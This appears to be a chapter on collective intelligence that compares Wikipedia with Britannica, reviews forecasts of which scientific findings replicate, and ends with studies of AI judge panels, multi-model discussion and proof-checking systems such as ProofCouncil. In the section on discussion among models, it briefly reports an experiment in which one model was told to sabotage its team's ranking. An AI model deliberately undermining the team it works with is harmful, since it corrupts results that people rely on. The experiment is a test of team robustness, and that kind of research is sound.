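The division of work makes it hard to compare the group with its best member. Nobody has written an entire encyclopaedia alone, so there is no individual score to compare with Wikipedia's. The best contributor on a narrow topic may well know more than the article, but nobody comes close to knowing everything in the encyclopaedia. Researchers therefore compare Wikipedia with other reference works, or study how articles vary with the number and mix of their editors. For science, they can ask scientists to predict results that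 nobody knows yet, which allows the usual comparison between a group's forecast and its members'.

### Wikipedia and Britannica

In 2005 the journal Nature took articles on 50 scientific topics from the websites of Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It sent each pair to an expert on the topic, who did not know which article came from which source. Nature's news staff counted the problems in the 42 usable reviews.

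| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept | 4 | 4 |
| Errors in the worst article, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev | 19 | 8 |

*Nature* concluded that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopaedia Britannica replied that the 162 errors *Nature* counted in Wikipedia were about a third more than the 123 it counted in Britannica, and demanded a retraction. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and complained of omissions that the rest of the article covered. Another received passages from two articles, joined by a phrase that Britannica had not written. *Nature* did not check its reviewers' claims, and Britannica argued that dozens of them were wrong.

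Nature (2006) responded that it had used excerpts from both encyclopaedias to keep the lengths comparable, and that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. It accepted that some reviewers might have been mistaken, but argued that they would have made the same sort of mistakes about both sources because they didn't know which was which.

Hiding the source is a good answer to the charge of bias, but unfounded complaints can still make the two encyclopaedias look more alike than they are. If 50 of the complaints about each were wrong, the true counts would be 112 errors for Wikipedia and 73 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would have 53% more errors instead of 32%. Hiding the source also doesn't correct for cutting one encyclopaedia's articles more heavily than the other's. On the other hand, the Mendeleev article alone accounts for 11 of Wikipedia's 39 extra errors. Britannica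 was probably somewhat more accurate on science in 2005, but 42 pairs of articles are too few to show by how much.

The average number of errors per article means little by itself. According to *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, topics with many errors in one encyclopaedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574). Either some topics are harder to write about or some reviewers were stricter. Giving both articles on a topic to the same reviewer keeps the comparison fair, but different reviewers might have found an average of two or eight errors per article.

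Britannica is also the work of a group, with thousands of contributors and advisers whom its editors select, so the test compared an open group with a selected one. It can't show a strong group advantage for either, because an expert on each topic could point out mistakes in both. Wikipedia still came surprisingly close to Britannica in accuracy, even though it gave a solar physicist no more authority over the article on the Sun than anyone else.

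Later comparisons have mostly concerned medicine. In 2014, German pharmacologists checked Wikipedia's information on 100 common drugs against standard textbooks. It agreed with the textbooks 99.7% of the time, but included only 84% of what they covered. A 2011 study of ten types of cancer found that Wikipedia was about as accurate as a professionally edited database for patients, though harder to read. Another 2014 study reported conflicts with published research in nine of ten articles on costly medical conditions, but critics disputed its methods. Tests like these can't show that Wikipedia is more accurate than the textbooks, because they count any disagreement against Wikipedia.

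### More editors, and editors who disagree

In 2008, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut tested whether Wikipedia articles improve when more people edit them. They found that additional editors made an article better only if the editors coordinated their work well, and made it worse if they did not. Editors can coordinate by discussing plans and changes on the article's talk page, or by leaving most of the writing to a few people while the others make small corrections. When an article had many editors, having a few people do most of the writing helped, but discussion did not.

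The number of possible disagreements probably explains why. Five editors form 10 pairs that could disagree, and 50 form 1,225. Kittur, Lee and Kraut add in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that coordination takes more effort when the parts of a task are closely connected. Editors can add villages to a list without consulting each other, but they all have to agree on the opening paragraph of an article on abortion.

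In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) found that Wikipedia articles were better when their editors were more politically polarized. The study covered more than 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science, and the pattern appeared in all three areas, especially politics. Each editor received a score from −1 to 1 based on how much they had written in articles on American liberalism and on American conservatism. An article's polarization was the variance of its editors' scores.

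In political articles, a one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of being in a higher quality class by about 19. One unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance in scores across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and under the same model, a 0.04 rise in polarization would increase the odds by about 12%.

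Both measures are also rough. A computer program rated the articles on a six-step scale, and it matches human editors' ratings exactly only 63% of the time. The political scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the party preferences of 28 editors who answered a survey. Editors also chose their articles rather than being assigned to them at random, so those who choose to work with political opponents may simply be better editors.

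The talk pages suggest a plausible mechanism, however. Polarized teams argued more but were less abusive, kept to fewer topics, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as its requirement for a neutral point of view. In the survey, editors said the worst conflicts arose when a lone editor challenged a like-minded group. These findings fit the hidden-profile experiments, in which groups discussed the options more thoroughly when their members began with different preferences.

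Shi and colleagues found that among articles with the same length and number of edits, those with more editors tended to be of lower quality. That agrees with Kittur and Kraut's result, since the same amount of work was spread over more people.

### How Wikipedia removes errors

Wikipedia saves every version of an article, so undoing a bad edit takes less effort than making one. Automated programs reverse obvious vandalism, often within seconds. Volunteers check a list of recent changes, and editors can ask for alerts about articles they care about. If two people keep reversing each other's edits, they are supposed to settle the dispute on the talk page. Administrators can lock the page or block someone who won't stop.

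Wikipedia also requires a published source for any claim that somebody might challenge. This makes answers more demonstrable, because an editor who knows the right date can point to a book instead of insisting. But the rule also leads Wikipedia to repeat any mistake its sources share.

Two researchers tested Wikipedia's editors by adding false statements to articles. In 2004 Alexander Halavais made 13 changes, and editors corrected all of them within hours. But he had made them all from one account, so an editor who noticed one could look up the rest. When the philosopher P. D. Magnus later inserted 36 false claims from different internet addresses, editors removed only between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. Magnus's test better measures how often editors catch an error without being led to it by another.

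Wikipedia errors last longest on pages with few visitors. Suppose each visit has a one in 1,000 chance of leading someone to fix a particular error. The error would last about a day on average on a page with 1,000 visits a day, but about 500 days on a page with two. In 2005, a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler might have been involved in the assassination of Robert Kennedy stayed in his biography for about four months.

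Articles with few edits also tend to have editors who lean to one side. Shi and colleagues found that the average political score of an article's editors moved towards zero as the number of editors grew. Some of that is arithmetic, since the average of many scores varies less than the average of a few, even if no editor corrects another. Better evidence comes from Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, who found that the wording of articles on US politics became more neutral as more editors worked on them.

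Organised groups are a different problem, because they can take over the system of correction. For about a decade, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. They slanted history articles towards nationalist views and blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares that edition with others in closely related languages. It describes political disagreement among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength, citing the research by Shi and colleagues. Wikipedia in a small language may have only a few dozen very active editors, so a determined group can outnumber the rest. More readers would not have solved the problem, because the administrators could block anyone who tried to correct errors.

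### Predicting which findings hold up

Scientists correct each other partly by repeating studies. In a replication, researchers run the same experiment on new participants, usually more of them. Most projects count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Other researchers can forecast which findings will replicate before the results are in, so comparing their forecasts with the results tests scientists' collective judgment.

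Anna Dreber and colleagues did this for psychology in 2015. Participants first stated the probability that each finding would replicate, then traded contracts that paid out if it did. Colin Camerer and colleagues included a similar exercise when they replicated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled these two projects with two others. They counted a market or survey as right if it gave at least a 50% chance of replication to a finding that replicated, or less than 50% to one that did not. The last column below shows how often someone who knew which outcome would be more common would have been right by predicting it every time.

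| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey average right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

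Researchers clearly know something about which findings will replicate, even though in economics their predictions were no better than those of someone who expected every finding to replicate. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings the markets predicted would fail, only three replicated, while about a third of those predicted to replicate failed. Market prices were too high overall, averaging 63 cents when 49% of findings replicated.

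The markets' advantage over the surveys is less clear. The difference between 73% and 66% could easily be chance. Gordon and colleagues also measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, and on that measure the markets were significantly better, with an average error of 0.384 against 0.423. But absolute error, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggeration. If a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, and that alone could explain much of the markets' lead. The surveys' error fell to 0.39 when the researchers treated each answer as a yes-or-no vote and used the share of "yes" votes as the forecast, which also gives more extreme forecasts.

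The forecasters also had little or no advantage over a simple rule. A study's p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect, so a lower value means stronger evidence. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%. These rates imply that someone who predicted replication only for findings in the first group would have been right about 75 times out of 103, as often as the markets. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) similarly concluded that this rule and a related statistical index perform nearly as well as markets and are much easier to apply to thousands of papers.

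*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports a direct test of whether trading improves forecasts. The researchers set each market's opening price from the finding's p-value and then let people trade. The opening prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69%, so trading did not help. The average of the whole survey was right 72% of the time and the average of the five top-ranked forecasters 76%. This is consistent with research on select crowds, though the differences are too small to prove much.

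The largest programme of this kind, called SCORE, published its main results in 2026. It was funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and covered papers from 2009 to 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. Its teams tried to replicate 164 papers, and 49% replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 individual claims replicated, or 55%.

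SCORE collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team ran surveys and prediction markets, while another had small groups discuss each paper using a structured procedure and then combined their forecasts mathematically. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two papers. Both were equally good at giving higher probabilities to findings that replicated than to those that did not.

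Three computer systems built for the same programme, using methods such as markets populated by trading bots, did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems failed to separate replicable claims from the rest. The programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about what current AI models could do.

A finding's fame is a poor guide to whether it will replicate. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, studied classic experiments on social psychology and decision-making, half of which had been cited more than about 1,000 times. Sixteen of the 28 experiments (57%) replicated. Forecasters had predicted a replication rate of 70% in the market and 65% in the survey, and their forecasts were only loosely related to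 which studies replicated.

### Predicting new experiments

The replication studies mostly compare ways of combining forecasts and provide little evidence about the best individual forecaster. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared a group's average forecast with its members' individual forecasts. Online workers did a dull typing task under different incentives, such as payment per point or a donation to charity, and 208 academic experts predicted how hard people would work under 15 of these incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual experts.

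That leaves about eight experts who beat the average, so there was no strong group advantage over the best member in hindsight. But those eight would have been hard to identify beforehand, because accuracy was unrelated to an expert's citations, academic rank, field or experience with similar experiments. For anyone choosing in advance on credentials, the average was a much better choice than any single expert.

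In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) covered a wider range of experiments, analysing 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the effects fairly well but overestimated them, much as the replication markets were too optimistic. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were slightly less accurate. Some people were consistently more accurate than others, though, so past scores may help identify good forecasters.

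Averaging also helps with practical choices. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* used forecasts from 863 academic experts about experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The task was in effect to pick the better of two policies. Individual experts were right 65% of the time, and the average of 30 experts was right 86% of the time. A majority vote among 30 independent people who are each right 65% of the time would be right about 95% of the time, so the experts probably shared many of their mistakes.

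Groups don't always have useful knowledge to combine. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants showed little ability to forecast the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses. The study was small, but it points to an important advantage in forecasting replications, where people can look at an original p-value that new hypotheses don't have.

### When agreement is evidence

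A scientific consensus usually concerns claims that many studies have already tested, so it should be more reliable than a forecast about one experiment. How much more reliable it is depends on how the scientists came to agree.

Suppose a certain kind of study supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each supporting study then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, provided that its errors are unrelated to those of the other studies. Starting from even odds:

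| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One supporting study | 80% |
| Three supporting studies with unrelated possible errors | 98% |
| Three supporting studies that would all make the same error | 80% |

The existence of atoms is a good example of a conclusion supported by unrelated methods. Around 1900, many physicists and chemists still doubted that atoms existed. By 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin could list more than a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. They relied on things as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and the helium given off by radium, and all gave answers between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. If atoms did not exist, agreement between such different methods would have been an extraordinary coincidence.

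The number of scientists who agree matters much less than the number of separate lines of evidence that led them to agree. A thousand scientists who believe something because they have read the same three papers have only three papers' worth of evidence, just as voters with correlated judgments count as fewer independent votes. The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that outsiders should trust a consensus when several kinds of evidence seem to support it, when the scientists share standards for judging evidence, and when they come from varied backgrounds. The last condition makes it less likely that they agree because of a shared interest or prejudice.

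The number of scientists arguably deserves more weight than this. Besides reading papers, scientists look for mistakes in them and try to build on the results, which often fails if the results are wrong. A young researcher can make a career by overturning an accepted theory. If many capable people have had the means and motive to refute a claim and none has succeeded, that is further evidence for the claim.

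This argument is strongest when failed attempts become public. Suppose 200 teams test an effect that doesn't exist. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about ten will get a significant result by chance, five of them in the predicted direction. If journals publish only those five, readers will see five separate studies that agree. The low replication rates in the social sciences suggest that published agreement there has sometimes arisen this way. A consensus is more trustworthy when researchers commit to publishing their results before they know them.

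### Dissenters who were right

In the early 1980s, most doctors believed stomach ulcers came from excess acid, often made worse by stress. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused most ulcers. Most specialists were sceptical, partly because they thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria.

The specialists' agreement on that point depended heavily on one line of evidence. In 1954 the American doctor E. D. Palmer examined more than 1,000 stomach samples and reported no such bacteria. Palmer used a stain that shows them poorly, and all the doctors who accepted Palmer's conclusion were relying on that stain. Warren later saw the bacteria clearly with a different one.

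In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Trials provided more persuasive evidence. In one that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who no longer had them. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

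On this question, two doctors were more accurate than the medical profession as a whole for about a decade. Dissenters who turn out to be wrong are usually forgotten, so famous cases like this one, which people often cite as a reason to take other dissenters seriously, make dissenters seem right more often than they are. Suppose 1,000 people reject a well-supported consensus and ten of them are right. If eight of those ten become famous, and so do eight of the 990 who are wrong, half of the famous dissenters will be right, compared with 1% of all dissenters.

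Credentials don't reliably identify who is right either. The chemist Linus Pauling had already won two Nobel Prizes when he began to claim that large doses of vitamin C helped cancer patients live longer. Two Mayo Clinic trials of high oral doses, published in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit.

In both cases, other doctors could run a trial and see who was right. Anyone with infected patients and antibiotics could check Marshall and Warren's claim, so the two didn't need to be more eminent than their critics. The correction still took about ten years, and would have been little help to a patient choosing a treatment in 1985. That patient could not have known that Marshall and Warren would be proved right, but a careful doctor might have noticed how much of the case against them rested on the belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and looked at some samples with Warren's stain.

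## Groups of AI models

Large language models are trained on much of the same text and then given similar further training. They may therefore share mistakes, much as the ulcer specialists did when they all relied on the same stain. Another copy of a model costs far less than another expert, so developers often use several models instead of one. They have the models vote, discuss a problem, or attempt it many times in parallel.

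### Panels of AI judges

AI developers often use other models as judges to grade huge numbers of answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether a panel of judges does better than a single one. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people.

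The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula given earlier, the nine judges therefore carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs from another source | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
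| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge was picked in hindsight, so luck would typically raise its score, but by less than two points with 1,000 items per task. That could hide a small real advantage for the panel on the first task, but it does not explain the panel's losses on the other three.

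On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagreed about. But the errors were just as correlated when the judges compared AI answers, a task with fixed right answers, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

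Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within the same company and 0.39 across companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised it only to 72.2%.

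Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they seem to share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) first tested ten judges, made by using two prompts with each of five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten had about 3.5 effective votes. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of AI answers. Each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together had only 1.4 effective votes.

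A panel with more effective votes can be less accurate. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok models had fewer effective votes but was right 93.3% of the time, because the small models in the mixed panel added many more mistakes along with their independent votes.

Correlated errors also make weak evidence look strong. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons, each with ten votes. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

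### Why some panels beat their best model

A panel of 15 models did worse than its best member on questions about Colombian law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked the models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Four of the 15 models beat the vote. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

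When some of the models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas doctors' wrong diagnoses can differ from one another.

Gemini was also significantly more accurate than each of the other 14 models, and the models ranked similarly across areas of law, so someone who had tested them on tax law would probably have picked a strong one for labour law. Track records are more useful for choosing models than for choosing economic forecasters, partly because models can answer hundreds of test questions cheaply.

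Another panel did beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers used AI judges to check labels on 12,726 products. The judges decided, for example, whether a listing showed that a laptop stand was silver, showed that it was not, or did neither. The 21 judges were seven models with three prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge.

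The errors on Kohli's second set of sentence pairs had almost the same correlation, 0.35, but that panel scored 6.5 points below its best judge. As with the panels of three described earlier, the result depends on whether outvoting the best judge corrects more answers than it spoils. Out of every 1,000 products, the best judge got 79 wrong and the panel 48, so outvoting that judge corrected 31 more answers than it spoiled. Out of every 1,000 sentence pairs, the best judge got 158 wrong and the panel 223, so outvoting it spoiled 65 more than it corrected.

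Voting usually lifts a panel above its average member, but the panel beats its best member only if this gain is larger than the best member's lead over the average. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Panel | Average member's accuracy | Best member's lead | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, first set of sentence pairs | 67.5% | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 15.9 | 9.7 |
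| 21 judges, product labels | 88.0% | 4.1 | 7.2 |

The law panel gained the most from voting but still scored below its best member, because its members' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Kurvers's team found the same pattern among doctors.

The product result somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of the reference labels without review because the panel agreed with them, so the panel was automatically scored as correct on those products. An expert later checked 400 of these labels and disagreed with 12. Allowing for such errors, the panel's true accuracy was probably about 93%. The best judge's score would also change, but it would overtake the panel's only if that judge had been right on about three-quarters of the mislabeled products. That seems unlikely because most judges made these mistakes, so the panel probably did have a strong group advantage,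 though one of less than three points.

For a fixed number of judges, using different models worked better than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for two prompts given to the same model and 0.34 for different models.

### Discussion among models

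A model that has found the right answer might persuade the others if it can explain its reasons. Pappu and colleagues tested this with teams of four models of varying ability, chosen from a list that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models had no assigned roles. They answered each question alone, discussed it for four rounds, and then voted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five standard tests, with 100 questions from each.

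| Test | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

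The paper reports that teams underperformed their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but those figures compare the teams with the last column. Against the best single model, the teams were 0.5 to 2 points behind on four tests and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. With 100 questions per test, only the MATH-500 gap is large enough to mean much. The teams showed no strong group advantage, but they nearly tied the best single model on most tests.

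Discussion beat a plain vote on all five tests. This seems to conflict with *Debate or Vote*, a 2025 paper by Choi, Zhu and Li. According to Pappu and colleagues, that paper found that voting produces nearly all the benefit when models debate and then vote. The results may differ because most research on groups of models uses copies of the same model, which gain less from discussion than the varied models in these teams.

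#### Finding an expert and using one

A team can waste an expert's knowledge because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows but doesn't follow them. To separate these causes, Pappu and colleagues ran survival exercises like the plane-crash task described earlier, in which teams rank 15 items after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. One member received the official experts' reasoning about each item. In some trials, the researchers also told the team which member that was.

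| Exercise | Team's extra error, expert not named | Team's extra error, expert named |
|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 79% | 82% |
| Yacht fire | 56% | 59% |

Extra error is how much larger the team's error was than the expert's. Naming the expert made no difference, so the paper concludes that the main problem is using expertise rather than finding it.

On the five tests, however, finding the expert was often the larger problem. When the researchers used the answer key to tell teams which model was strongest on each question, accuracy rose from 76% to 83% on GPQA Diamond, from 51% to 60% on SimpleQA and from 63% to 75% on MATH-500. These gains closed more than half the gap between the team's score and the "at least one right" score on each test. A real team could not get this help, because it would not have the answer key. The survival exercises are weaker evidence about current models than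 the tests are, because they used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Transcripts suggest that the small models failed to use their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one moon exercise, other members wanted to rank a heating unit higher. The expert refused, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature, and another member then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of three exercises, teams that compromised more did worse, and teams whose other members deferred to the expert did better. The pattern in the third was similar but not statistically clear.

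Teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two members to four and then eight. But their results hardly changed when the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team's performance.

Compromise can explain both findings. Suppose an item belongs in first place, the expert puts it there, and everyone else puts it ninth. If a team of four averages its members' rankings, the item ends up seventh, and in a team of eight it ends up eighth. Now suppose an item belongs in fifth place, a saboteur puts it 15th, and everyone else is right. The average is 7.5 in a team of four and about 6.3 in a team of eight. Giving everyone equal weight limits the influence of both the saboteur and the expert, especially in larger teams.

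The paper contrasts these teams with human teams, which it says reliably match an expert once they know who the expert is. That comparison relies on studies from 1982 to 2002, since no people took part in the new experiment. Human groups also often fail to match the expert when nobody identifies that person, as the Romanian students did in the plane-crash exercise.

#### Facts held by different models

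Models also struggle with hidden profiles, where the decisive facts are split among the members. Pappu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Naito and Shirado that tested models on 65 such tasks and found failures like those of human groups. In their own version, teams ranked four candidates for student president, and each member had private information about one candidate. The teams' extra error was 66% when nobody told them who knew what. It fell to 17% when the researchers told them who the expert on each candidate was, and that remaining 17% was small enough to be due to chance.

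This result is more hopeful than those from the survival exercises. If each model has its own subject, the others can defer to it on that subject without giving up a competing answer. A developer can often arrange this, for example by telling every model which documents the others have read.

Putting many models in one place does not make them share what they know. MoltBook is a social network for AI agents (models that act on their own), with more than two million accounts. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted difficult questions, scattered facts and simple counting games there. The replies were far less accurate than answers from leading models working alone, and most posts got no reply. Agents that responded often combined the scattered facts correctly, so the main problem was low participation. Nobody had given the agents a reason to work together, so this is weak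 evidence about organised teams.

### Many attempts and a checker

Groups of models should do much better when there is a reliable way to check answers, because only one attempt then has to succeed and the other models don't have to accept it. Programmers can test code, and mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, Lean gives a yes-or-no verdict that does not depend on trusting the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

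With a perfect checker, independent attempts follow the same formula as "truth wins" in human groups. At a 5% success rate, a vote would usually be hopeless, but 100 attempts would almost always include a success. The benefit is much smaller if the model can solve some problems and has no chance at others:

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has a 5% chance | 40% of problems have a 12.5% chance, the rest have none |
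|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |

A single attempt at each problem can't distinguish these two cases, but repeated attempts by AI tend to resemble each other. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), the results cited in different AI proofs overlap nearly twice as much with each other as with those cited in human proofs. The pattern held across independent runs and different models. This overlap doesn't prove that attempts fail on the same problems, but it makes the second column a more realistic guide than the first.

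Mistakes by the checker limit the method more severely. Suppose 5% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones. More attempts raise the chance that the checker will accept something, but the first answer it accepts still has only about a 51% chance of being right. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, that chance rises to 84%.

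### ProofCouncil and First Proof

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the system of the same name, which uses language models to check other language models' proofs. One model, the author, writes a proof. A second, the critic, looks for gaps, and the author revises. The author can also request calculations or send a question to a council of three models, which answer without seeing each other's replies. Every three rounds, a fresh critic that has not seen the earlier exchanges takes over. The system returns a proof as finished only if a fresh critic accepts it.

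On one problem, the critic that had followed the work accepted an incomplete proof at seven different stages, while fresh critics with no memory of the earlier discussion rejected it every time. All the critics were copies of the same model, so clearing that memory can make a second opinion more independent.

The critics still accepted one proof that human referees rejected for relying on a claim that the cited papers did not support. They also rejected another proof at every stage, although referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. Critics are also unlikely to notice when the author has misread the problem, because they tend to read it the same way. In a separate trial on open problems, two of the 21 answers that mathematicians reviewed solved an easier problem than the one they had asked about.

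A newer version of ProofCouncil took part in an October 2026 test by First Proof, a non-profit organisation that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions are not yet public. Each system had 24 hours, one try at each of ten problems and no human help. About 30 experts then graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models used, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives all five scores:

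| System | Models used | Problems solved out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the problems because wrong answers could lose points. MerLean also made repeated calls to GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. Organising a model's work into many steps can therefore worsen the results as well as improve them.

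First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. ProofCouncil's $189 per problem may be cheap for a mathematician who badly needs a proof. But the comparison does not show that the models gained anything by working together, because ProofCouncil spent 52 times as much, could use a stronger version of Astra as well as models from other companies, and led by only two problems.

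A fairer comparison would give GPT-6 Astra the same budget, which would pay for about 52 attempts at each problem. If each attempt at a problem it missed had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of the 52 was right. Astra would then have to identify the correct attempt, perhaps by acting as its own critic. The October test can't show whether ProofCouncil's advantage came from its mix of models, its critics or simply the extra computing.

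This evidence mainly lacks comparisons at equal cost. The multi-agent studies described earlier show that a group's lead can disappear when a single model gets the same resources. *Par for the Proof* (2026) gives a small example, in which late-2026 models had to shorten Lean proofs for no more than $3 each. On six hard problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.2 alone and 80.8 when it planned the work and delegated it to a cheaper model. Delegation did not help here, though six problems are too few to show that it hurts.

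### Ten thousand agents

The largest group effort so far produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems. The proof, which OpenAI published in September 2026, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

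If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. The group clearly saved time, since no individual agent could have done that much work in four days. But one successful run can't show whether 10,000 agents were better than 100 agents running 100 times as long, or how much the agents built on each other's ideas.

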